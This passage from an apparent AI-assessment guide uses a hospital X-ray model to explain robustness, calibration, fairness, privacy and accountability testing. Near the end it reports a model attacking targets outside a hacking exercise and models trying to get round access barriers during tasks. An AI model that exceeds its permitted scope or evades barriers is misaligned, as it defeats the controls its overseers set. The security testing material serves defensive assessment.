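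A simplified example shows why testing with deliberately chosen changes finds failures that random noise misses. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. If a tester changes every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01 (√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the tester instead changes every pixel by the same amount in the harmful direction, the effects add up and the score moves by 1 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), which is 100 times as far.

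A search for adversarial examples can prove that a model has a weakness, but a poor search can miss one that exists. For one set of competition problems, the designers ran a standard search with 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points and kept only images for which it found nothing. Verification tools still had to determine whether those images were safe. A test report should state the type of search, the number of steps and the number of restarts, because a failure to find adversarial examples means little without these details. Security tests also depend on the threat model from the requirements phase.

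### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee even for networks that are too large for other formal tools. It makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, and its label cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that the model gives the top label to a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.32. If p is 0.5 or less, the formula gives no guarantee.

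The radius is a straight-line distance over all pixels together. For an image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.32 allows a change of almost 0.32 to one pixel, but only about 0.0032 to each pixel if all of them change, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 shades. The guarantee therefore covers very slight changes and would not cover those caused by using a different scanner or rotating the image.

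Testers can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so they should use a lower confidence bound for p in the formula. If 90 of 100 copies receive the same label, the one-sided 95% lower bound for p is about 0.84, and the certified radius falls from 0.32 to 0.24. Using more copies would bring the radius closer to 0.32 but take longer. With 1,000 copies per image, the hospital's 500 daily X-rays would require 500,000 runs of the model.

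A larger σ does not always increase the radius, because the added noise also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. The provider has to deploy the smoothed classifier, since the guarantee does not apply to the original model. The smoothed classifier's sensitivity therefore needs a separate test, as noise may hide the faint edge of a small collapse.

Smoothing and worst-case search together bound the smallest change to an image that fools a smoothed classifier. If the certified radius for an image is 0.32 and a search finds a change of size 0.9 that fools the classifier, the smallest such change is between 0.32 and 0.9.

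### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

Sometimes the best response to an input is to leave the decision to a person. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs from outside the application domain. Schweighofer and colleagues define these as inputs x for which p(x) ≤ ε, where p(x) is how likely x is within the domain and ε is a small limit. Since nobody knows p(x) for X-rays, detectors may instead check for low confidence in the model's output, estimate p(x) with another model, or measure how far an image is from the training images. Others use a network trained to compress and rebuild chest X-rays, and reject images that it rebuilds badly, such as an X-ray of a hand.

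TÜV Austria requires companies to define the unfamiliar situations they expect and collect test data for each. The company chooses the detector's cut-off on one dataset and measures the detector's performance on another. For the hospital group, the situations could include X-rays of children, X-rays of other parts of the body and images that cut off part of a lung. The group should report the results for each situation separately, because a detector might catch every X-ray of a hand and miss most X-rays of children. Even good results are only weak evidence that the detector will catch situations that nobody thought of.

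The group also needs to know how often the detector rejects suitable images. A false rejection rate of 1% would send five X-rays a day back to the usual reading order. Rejections can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a detector rejects 10 of 100 images with a collapsed lung and the model flags 88 of the other 90. The model's sensitivity is 98% on the images the detector accepted, but the sensitivity of the whole system should be calculated on all 100 images, which gives 88%.

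For inputs inside the domain, the model's confidence can help people decide when to check an answer. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. Testers can check this by grouping images with similar scores. If 200 images have scores of about 0.8 but only 120 of them (60%) show a collapsed lung, the model is overconfident. AESIA lists standard corrections, such as isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores without changing their order. Developers have to fit the correction and test it on different data.

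A model can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gave every X-ray a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated at the hospital, where 2% of images show a collapsed lung, but it could not distinguish patients with the condition from those without it. Testers should therefore also remove the least certain answers step by step and check whether accuracy on the rest improves. If it does not, the uncertainty estimates do not help radiologists decide which answers to check.

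Uncertainty has two sources, which several models trained for the same task can help to separate. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50:50 choice and 0 for a certain answer. Schweighofer and colleagues give the relationship

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between them

If two models both give an image a score of 0.5, perhaps because it is too blurred for anyone to read, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and none of it comes from disagreement. If one model gives it 0 and the other 1, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement. More training data of that kind might help in the second case but probably not in the first.

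ISO/IEC's draft suggests that low entropy across all predictions is a sign of robustness. Low entropy alone is poor evidence, because a model can be confidently wrong, especially on unfamiliar data. Testers should compare the model's confidence with its accuracy under each changed condition, not only on ordinary images.

### When several tests need a correction

Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of passing a model that does not meet the requirement. If a model fails to meet any of five requirements and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one by luck can be as high as

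1 − 0.95^5 = 0.226

or 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each of the five then has to reach the 1% level, which keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%.

No correction is needed if the system is accepted only when it passes all five tests. A system that doesn't meet a requirement would be wrongly accepted only if it passed the test for that requirement, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Having to pass the other four tests cannot make a wrong acceptance more likely, whether or not the tests are independent.

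Schweighofer and colleagues want to limit the chance of even one false pass across all tests of minimum performance requirements. This is stricter than necessary when a certificate depends on passing every test, and it makes good models more likely to fail. A good model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all (0.8^5), and correcting for multiple tests would reduce this further. Using a larger sample is a better use of effort.

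A correction for multiple testing is necessary when a single pass is enough to justify releasing or using a model. This is the case if a provider tests five versions of a model and releases whichever one passes, or repeats a failed test on new data until the model passes. It is also the case if a hospital tests a model on five types of scanner and plans to use it on any type where it passes. The protocol should state whether a single pass is enough, because the same five results can justify different conclusions depending on the rule.

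### Results for the X-ray model

The model flags 282 of the 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung. The table gives the results by scanner, with one-sided 95% lower bounds. The model meets a requirement at the 5% level if the lower bound is above the threshold.

| Images | Flagged | Sensitivity | Lower bound | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 of 300 | 0.94 | 0.91 | Above 0.90 |
| Fixed scanners | 204 of 210 | 0.97 | 0.94 | No separate requirement |
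| Portable scanners | 78 of 90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | Above 0.85 |

The overall result passes, with a p-value of about 0.01, assuming the images are independent. If they provided only as much evidence as 200 independent images, the same 94% would still pass, but it would fail if they provided only as much as 100.

The model does not pass on portable scanners, even though its measured sensitivity of 0.87 is higher than 0.85. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.85 would flag at least 78 of 90 cases about 40% of the time. The model needed to flag 83 to pass. Its true sensitivity may well be above 0.85, but it could also be as low as 0.79. What to do about this has to be decided in the approval phase.

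The model's overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of scanners. If portable scanners produced 70% of the cases instead of 30%, and its sensitivity on each scanner type stayed the same, its expected overall sensitivity would fall from 0.94 to just under 0.90. The hospital could cause this by buying more portable scanners, without anyone changing the model.

More portable images could settle the question, but the number needed depends on the model's true sensitivity on portable scanners. If that sensitivity is 0.90, about 280 cases would give the model an 80% chance of passing. The hospital sees about three such cases a day, so collecting them would take around three months. If the sensitivity is 0.87, the same chance of passing would require about 1,900 cases, which would take more than a year and a half to collect.

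## Testing security, safety, fairness, privacy and accountability

The hospital group now knows how often its model finds collapsed lungs under ordinary conditions, but not yet what an attacker could do to the system, what happens when a server fails, whether some patients get worse results than others, or what the model reveals about the patients whose X-rays it was trained on. Testers should investigate these questions on the complete system, including its server, worklist and logs, because many failures happen outside the model.

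| Property | Question | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Can an attacker from the threat model make the system fail? | The testers' access, time and tools, and all their attempts, including failed ones |
| Safety | Do patients stay safe when a component fails or an unsuitable image arrives? | The list of faults, the expected response to each, and logs with times |
| Fairness | Does the model make more mistakes for some groups than for others? | Counts of each kind of error by group, with intervals |
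| Privacy | Can someone use the model to find out whose data trained it, or to recover those data? | Attack results for individual patients, and the settings of any protection |
| Accountability | Can the organisation reconstruct a past decision and name who was responsible? | The sample of decisions and the result of each attempt to reproduce them |

### Security

Testers imitate the attackers described in the threat model, with the same access. Some testers should have the X-ray model itself, in case an attacker obtains a copy. Others should start with only the access of an ordinary hospital employee. They may find an easier route, such as editing the worklist instead of altering an X-ray. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists, advises organisations to plan for such tests early. The tests can take weeks if an outside company has to agree the scope, sign contracts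 and come back for a retest.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) defines the attack success rate, a common measure, as the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after an attack. This excludes inputs the model already got wrong, so its ordinary mistakes don't inflate the figure. The hospital group should report separate rates for attacks that hide a collapsed lung and attacks that cause a false alarm, since the first kind does more harm.

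The most common source of false confidence is testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it. The defence may remove only the weakness that a known attack uses and leave others in place. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) describes attacks that try to identify which data was used to develop a language model. One defence reduced the attack's AUC to 0.548, where guessing would give 0.5, but the AUC rose to 0.694 when the attackers took the defence into account. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports the same problem for image recognition, though some defences held up much better than others. Testers should therefore know how each defence works and have time to adapt their attacks to it.

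There is no agreed standard for how hard testers should try to attack an AI system. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-tier simulated attacks second among the most cost-effective improvements to AI security. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells such tests.

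### Safety

The main safety test is fault injection, in which testers cause faults on purpose and watch what the system does. For the X-ray model, they could disconnect the server, cut off an image file halfway, delay the results by an hour, or send in X-rays of a hand or a child. The group writes down the correct response to each fault beforehand. Usually the worklist should return to its normal reading order within a set time, the staff should receive a message, and the log should record the time and the cause.

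The measure is the share of injected faults that lead to the correct response, listed by type of fault. Correct responses to 19 out of 20 faults would be a poor result if the one the system mishandled was a server failure. Testers should also check what happens after a fault, because images that arrived while the server was down may never reach the model.

A clean shutdown is the easiest fault to detect, so testing for it can give testers false confidence. A broken model that keeps running and gives every X-ray a low score is more dangerous, because radiologists would think that few patients were ill that day. *Auditing AI systems in practice* recommends checking that scores stay within their expected range, but this check would miss the fault because each low score is normal for a healthy patient.

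An alarm for long runs of unflagged images could catch this fault. A model that exactly met the hospital's limits would flag 58 of 500 images a day, or 11.6%. If flags occur independently, the expected number of false alarms from runs of 75 unflagged images is

58 × 0.884^75 ≈ 0.006 per day

or about two a year. The alarm would catch a silent model after 75 images, which is less than four hours of average traffic. Testers should then silence the model on purpose and confirm that the alarm works.

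Someone should run one of the tests during a night shift, when the radiologists have the least time to read everything in the usual order.

### Fairness

Schweighofer and colleagues list neglect of bias among the common problems in their audits. Earlier research cited in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found, for example, that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients. Test groups can also be based on how staff took the image. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares results by sex, age, race and the view from which the X-ray was taken.

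The basic test is to count each kind of error in each group and calculate an interval for each error rate. Suppose 30 of the hospital's 300 positive cases come from one group of patients, and the model flags 28 of those 30 and 254 of the other 270.

| | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 28 of 30 | 93% | 78% to 99% |
| Other patients | 254 of 270 | 94% | 91% to 97% |

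The two sensitivities are almost the same, but 30 cases are too few to tell whether treatment is equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points worse for the group to about 5 points better, which is consistent with a serious gap or none.

To estimate the group's sensitivity to within about 3 points, the hospital would need around 240 positive cases from that group. At one such case a day, collecting them would take eight months. Unlabelled images can sometimes reduce the number of labelled images needed. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) compares how well a model detects enlarged hearts in men and women. Adding 64,740 unlabelled X-rays to 500 labelled by radiologists reduced the variance of the estimated gap in sensitivity by 60.9%, about as much as labelling two and a half times as many X-rays would have.

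The choice of measure matters too. When groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the condition, equal error rates conflict not only with calibration but also with flagging the same share of each group. Consider two groups of 100 patients and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
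| Cases flagged | 8 of 10 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False alarms | 9 of 90 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients flagged | 17 of 100 (17%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Flags that are correct | 8 of 17 (47%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The model has equal error rates in both groups, but it flags more patients in group B, and its flags are more often correct there. Equalising the share of patients flagged would require removing seven flags from group B. If all seven were false alarms, the false alarm rate in group B would fall to about 1%, compared with 10% in group A. If all seven were real cases, the model's sensitivity in group B would fall to 45%.

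The conflict follows from an identity that Rivas and Frank use. If b is a group's base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then

share flagged = b × s + (1 − b) × f

When s and f are the same in both groups, the shares differ by (b_B − b_A) × (s − f), which here is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if s = f. If s = f, the model is useless because it flags sick and healthy patients equally often.

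Equal base rates do not make the measures interchangeable either. Rivas and Frank prove that two groups can have identical flag rates and any difference in sensitivity. In the most extreme case, half the people in each group have the condition, and the model flags everyone who has it in one group and everyone who doesn't in the other. It then flags 50% of each group, but its sensitivity is 100% in the first and 0% in the second.

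For this reason, equal flag rates do not show that a diagnostic model is fair, and neither does equal accuracy. If 2% of patients in each group have the condition, a model that never flags anyone is 98% accurate for every patient group. The hospital group chose equal sensitivity in its requirements, so the test should compare sensitivity across patient groups, along with false alarm rates.

### Privacy

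A membership inference test checks whether someone can tell that a particular patient's data were in the training set. Models often behave slightly differently on data they were trained on. Testers can train several models with a patient's X-rays and several without, compare their outputs on those X-rays, and decide which group the tested model more closely resembles.

An average result can hide a serious privacy risk. Suppose testers try to identify the 10,000 patients in a model's training data from a group of 20,000 people. Their attack reliably identifies 500 of these patients and wrongly flags only 10 outsiders, but it cannot distinguish the other training patients from outsiders. Its AUC would be about 0.525, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, yet 98% of the people it flagged would be training patients. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*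 (2025) therefore measures risk by the share of training members that an attack identifies at a low false positive rate. In this example, the attack identifies 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The problem also occurs in medical models. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* found that attacks succeeded almost perfectly on some patients even when the overall result was close to guessing. Under-represented groups were more exposed, including groups defined by the type of imaging. The hospital should therefore report results for individual patients, and separately for the group X-rayed on portable scanners. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) points out that a record missed by a strong attack may still be vulnerable to another, so the hospital should also use several attacks.

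Researchers disagree about how well membership inference tests measure real risk. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, conclude that the attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on them in tests can lead developers to sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary protection. According to *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), tests also overstate the risk when testers repeatedly draw the training data for their comparison models from the same limited pool.

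An attacker also needs to know something about the patient beforehand. Someone who already has a patient's X-ray may learn little from discovering that it was in the training set, unless being in that set reveals a diagnosis. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) sensibly proposes that, when testing models trained on health records, the information needed for a successful attack should not already identify one individual. A high success rate is best treated as a sign that the model has memorised patient data and needs further tests, not as a count of patients harmed.

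Extraction tests check whether training data can be recovered from a model. With a language model, testers can supply the beginning of a training record and check whether the model completes it. To avoid using real personal data, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained their models on facts about invented authors in *Defenses at Odds*. For image models, testers can try to reconstruct training images from the weights.

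Tests can only find leaks that the testers look for. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against all such attacks by adding random noise during training, so that no single record can influence the model much. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much more likely any result can become because of one record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε gives more protection. Together, ε and δ also limit membership inference. The share of members an attack finds can be at most e^ε times its false accusation rate, plus δ. If δ is negligible and the false accusation rate is 0.1%, an attack can find at most 0.27% of members with ε = 1, and 2% with ε = 3. With ε = 9, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees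 almost no protection at that rate, although real attacks may find far fewer members than the limit allows.

A provider's claim to use differential privacy is falsely reassuring unless the provider states ε, δ and what counts as one record. If a record is one image, a patient with four images has weaker protection than a patient with one. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each image becomes ε = 4 for the patient. The guarantee also covers only what people can learn from the model. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency, warns that differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data, so a thief who breaks into the server can still take the original X-rays.

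### Accountability

To test accountability, an assessor draws logged decisions at random and tries to reproduce each one from the recorded image, model version and settings. For the X-ray model, the settings include the score above which it flags an image and any adjustment to the image's brightness. The new score should match the logged one within a small tolerance set beforehand, since different hardware may round numbers differently.

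The measure is the share of decisions that the assessor can reproduce. If 59 randomly chosen decisions all match, the hospital group can conclude with 95% confidence that more than 95% of its logged decisions are reproducible. The assessor must choose the sample, because a provider that chooses the examples will pick ones that work.

A language model may be unable to reproduce a logged output exactly. For systems whose outputs vary, the VDA recommends validation through traceable mechanisms, such as defined rules and limits. The log therefore has to contain the original output, and the assessor can repeat the request several times to check whether the new outputs stay within the agreed limits.

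A large log that nobody has tried to use is a common source of false assurance. It may contain every score but not the image each score was based on, or it may refer to "the current model" without a version number. Sampling from the log also cannot reveal decisions missing from it, so the assessor should also pick some X-rays from the hospital's archive and check that each has a log entry.

Besides reproducing decisions, the assessor should take a few known mistakes and find out who learned of them, who had the authority to act, and what they did. Reproducing a decision does not show that it was right, or that anyone would respond if it was wrong.

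### When improving one property worsens another

Each of these tests may be one that some version of a system passes, even if no single version passes them all. Developers usually defend against adversarial examples by including them in the training data, a method called adversarial training. This tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, but papers often omit the comparison needed to measure the loss.

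*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, in four categories that differ in the images and the permitted attack. The adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the category. About half of the comparisons used only a similar design, but with exact matches the range was still 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two of the adversarially trained models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

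Whether this cost is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Rivas and Frank trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and on everyone else:

| Model | Training | Ordinary data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% |
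| Small neural network | Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| Small neural network | Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% |

For logistic regression, a simple statistical model, adversarial training loses 2.4 points on ordinary data and gains 7.8 under attack. If q is the share of inputs that attackers alter, it breaks even when

(1 − q) × 2.4 = q × 7.8

which gives q = 0.24. It improves average accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 24% of all inputs. For the neural network, the figure is about 6%. Few hospitals would face attacks on that scale, but one successful attack may do more damage than many ordinary errors, so the provider should weight both by their consequences.

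Adversarial training can also make error rates less equal between groups. In the logistic regression model, sensitivity on ordinary data was higher for men than for women, and the gap grew from 12.2 to 17.3 points after adversarial training. The increase is uncertain, because Rivas and Frank ran each experiment only three times and the gap varied by more than 4 points between runs. In the neural network, the gap hardly changed. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), an overview of such conflicts, describes larger disparities between classes as a known side effect of adversarial training.

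Correcting a disparity in one fairness measure may reverse the disparity in another. When Rivas and Frank also trained the logistic regression model to flag men and women at more similar rates, the difference in flag rates fell from 18.5 to 9.1 points. But sensitivity fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by only 4.5 for women, leaving it 3 points higher for women. Balanced accuracy fell to 69.1%. Most of the apparent improvement came from flagging fewer men. A hospital that evened out flag rates this way would miss more sick patients in one group while detecting few additional cases in the other.

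Noise added to protect privacy can also do more harm to small groups. Training limits each image's influence and then adds the same amount of noise regardless of group, so the noise obscures a pattern that appears in 30 images much more easily than one that appears in 3,000.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured this trade-off on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. At the strictest privacy budget (ε ≤ 1), the average AUC fell by 0.05 for models pretrained on other chest X-rays and by 0.18 for those pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. Results were usually worst for patients aged 70 or over. For the models pretrained on chest X-rays, the gap between the best and worst age groups widened slightly, from 0.039 to 0.044.

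Models that were not pretrained on other images had the smallest age gap, 0.036. But their AUC was between 0.46 and 0.54 in every group, which is about as good as guessing. A small gap is useful only if the model also performs well enough in the worst-off group.

The better results also depended on first training the models on chest X-rays from patients whom the guarantee did not cover, because the privacy budget applied only to the final training data. Protecting those patients too lowered the average AUC by about another 0.05.

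Similar conflicts arise when developers add protections to a language model one after another. Meng and colleagues tried 144 ordered combinations of safety, privacy and fairness measures on six models. In 57 of them, the later measure achieved its own aim but weakened the earlier protection. In all 12 combinations where adversarial safety training followed a fairness measure, it undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain. They trained each combination only once, so the counts may not hold in general, but the order clearly mattered. Developers should therefore repeat all five sets of tests on the final version, even if they changed it to improve only one property.

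### Reporting a trade-off

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) assesses fairness, data protection, reliability and other areas separately before considering them together. This order is sensible because a combined score, such as an average risk rating, can hide a serious weakness. The assessor should first reject any version of the system that fails a minimum requirement, then any version that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. Choosing among the remaining versions involves trade-offs between these areas.

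For that choice, the report should compare the protected version with an unprotected one on the same test data, and give the results for the worst-off group as well as the average. The figures from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues for models that started from chest X-rays could appear like this:

| | Without privacy noise | With ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| AUC in the worst-off group | 0.84 | 0.78 |
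| Sensitivity | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| False alarm rate | 21.9% | 27.9% |

These are averages over five findings and five datasets, so they do not predict how the hospital's model would perform. But they show why the report should include both kinds of error, because if it gave only sensitivity, a provider could hide most of the loss by flagging more patients.

Percentages are hard to weigh against each other, so the assessor should also translate them into consequences. With 10 collapsed lungs and 490 other X-rays a day, the same changes would mean about one more missed case every three days and 29 more false alarms every day. In return, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of images from outside the training set could identify at most about 0.27% of the training images. The report should add the uncertainty of each figure and list the alternatives the provider tried. For example, Tayebi Arasteh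 and colleagues roughly halved the loss in AUC on two datasets by training only small added parts of the network instead of all its weights.

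## Assessing a system built on another company's general-purpose model

The tests described so far require someone on the project to have access to the training data and the model. Many organisations now build on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company runs on its own servers. They send it text over the internet and often see only the text it returns.

Suppose the hospital group in the X-ray example wants a general-purpose model to read the referral letters that arrive with X-rays and fill in three fields on the worklist: when the symptoms began, whether the patient has had a collapsed lung before, and whether the patient already has a chest drain. The supplier develops the model. The hospital group builds the rest of the system and puts it into service under its own name, which makes the group both a provider and a deployer under the AI Act. The group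 therefore takes on a provider's duties while knowing far less about the model than a provider normally does.

The assessment goes through the same phases, but the group has to replace some of the usual checks:

| Phase | What the group lacks | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | A model with a limited purpose | Restrict the task |
| Data management | Access to the training data | Build a private test set |
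| Model building | The weights and training records | Get the supplier's documentation and list the gaps |
| Evaluation | Outputs that stay the same between runs | Repeat each test, report the spread, and test the whole system |
| Approval | A model that stays as tested | Fix the version |
| Monitoring | Control over changes | Retest on every change |

### What the supplier has to disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build on them. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but suppliers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. The documentation must include at least:

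- the intended tasks, the kinds of system the model can be part of, and the acceptable use policy
- the release date, the licence and the ways of getting access
- the architecture and the number of weights
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed for integration
- information on the type and origin of the training and test data, and on how the supplier selected them.

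The supplier must also publish a summary of the model's training content. It can protect its trade secrets while meeting these duties. Suppliers of free, open-source models need not provide the documentation unless the Act classifies the model as posing a systemic risk. For high-risk systems, Article 25 will require a written agreement on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs.

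The hospital group can therefore learn that the training data included medical websites, but not whether the data included a particular test question. The list does not mention test results, so the group has no clear right to see the tests the model failed. The group also will not learn how often the model misreads letters by doctors who write in a second language, because the supplier has probably never measured this.

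*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) states that competition makes suppliers less open about their data and model designs, though some release part of this information. If the group ran a downloadable model on its own servers, it could keep one version for as long as it liked, and patient letters would never leave the hospital. However, it would usually still be unable to see the training data.

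Researchers studying robustness audits have paid little attention to this dependence on other companies. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 audit requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Only two of the 586 substantive comments led to a new requirement, and both concerned models, data, software or services from other companies. Under the resulting 44th requirement, an audit should identify the external components that can affect a robustness claim, assess how the system's behaviour could change if those components fail or are changed, and state how being unable to examine them limits its conclusion.

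Nobody has rated this requirement, because it came out of the survey. Two comments are weak evidence of what practitioners want, but the requirement is sensible and takes little effort to follow. The hospital group could start with an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets, software and settings that its system depends on. For each item, it would note the supplier, the version and anything the hospital group can't check.

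### Restricting the task

A general-purpose model can write poems, translate contracts and answer medical questions. Nobody can define an application domain this broad precisely enough to draw test samples from it, so the group should make claims only about its own task. The domain for that task could be typed letters of up to three pages about adult patients. The model may answer "yes", "no" or "not stated" in two of the fields, and give a date or "not stated" in the third. Without "not stated", the model would have to guess whenever a letter didn't include the information.

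This restriction also means testing takes much less work. A program can compare three short answers with the correct ones, whereas a person would have to read and judge every free-text summary.

The group should enforce the restriction with ordinary software that rejects any other output and gives staff no box for typing their own questions. Instructions to the model help but are less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

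### Building a private test set

Suppliers of general-purpose models train them on huge amounts of text, which may include published tests and their answers. A model can then score well on a test by reproducing answers from its training data. This is a form of data leakage, but the group cannot search for duplicates because it has no access to that data.

Suppliers have the same concern about their own results. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. Because older flaws might have been in the model's training data, the company also built a version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. The hospital group can likewise test the model on letters written after the model's release, which cannot have been in that version's training data. A later version might have been trained on them, so the group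 needs new letters from time to time.

Published scores can also change after release. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed several results after publishing them on 3 September. Some of Astra's scores rose, and some for models from its competitor Anthropic fell. On 22 September, OpenAI also revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had run the tests with the wrong settings. Corrections like these are better than leaving errors in place, but someone who used the scores to choose a model in early September would have relied on figures that later changed.

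Even a correct score may measure something the hospital doesn't need. The clinician version of HealthBench rewards long answers, so OpenAI subtracts points for length, which lowers the score of GPT-5.5, an older model, from 57.2 to 51.8. Neither score predicts how well a model fills in the hospital's three fields.

The group could collect 200 recent letters and have two people independently fill in the fields for each one. It should remove names and other identifying details and never publish the letters. Testing still sends the letters to the supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping them or training on them. The staff who write the model's instructions need a separate set of letters, so that they don't see the 200 test letters.

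### Repeating each test

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same letter can produce different answers. Suppliers often let customers turn this randomness down. Small differences can remain because the server processes many customers' requests together and may round its calculations differently each time.

A task that the system passes in 90% of runs is passed five times in a row only

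0.9^5 = 0.59

or 59% of the time, if the runs are independent. To pass five times in a row with a probability of 90%, it would need to pass almost 98% of individual runs. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence. A tester would have to run a letter that fails 10% of the time 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Suppose the group runs the system once on each of the 200 letters, and it fills in all three fields correctly for 180. The system may always succeed on those 180 letters and always fail on the other 20, or it may succeed on every letter 90% of the time. The group can tell these cases apart by running each letter five times, since 90% of the letters would pass all five runs in the first case but only about 59% in the second. The remedies differ too. Consistent failures may share a cause that the group can find, such as an unusual letter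 format. If the failures are random, the system could process each letter three times and accept an answer only if all three runs agree.

The group should report the average, the lowest and highest scores, and the share of letters that passed every run. If five runs gave 181, 176, 183, 178 and 182 correct letters out of 200, the average would be 90% and the range 88% to 91.5%. This range reflects only the variation between runs. The results also depend on which letters were sampled, and with 200 letters the 95% interval for a score of 90% runs from about 85% to 94%. Five runs on the same 200 letters provide less evidence than 1,000 different letters.

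The protocol should state in advance which figure has to meet the threshold. The average suits the hospital's task, since the system reads each letter once. For an agent that has to complete five such steps in a row, the 59% matters more.

### Fixing the version and retesting

Many suppliers offer a model under a general name, which always points to the newest version, and a dated name for one fixed version. The group should use the dated name and record it with every output.

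New versions can appear faster than a careful assessor can test them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an update to two models on 7 October, 15 days after the company added information about them to the GPT-6 Astra system card. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

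A model's behaviour can change a lot between versions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model meets a barrier during a task, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. This improves safety, but a deployer's system that had relied on such workarounds would complete fewer tasks.

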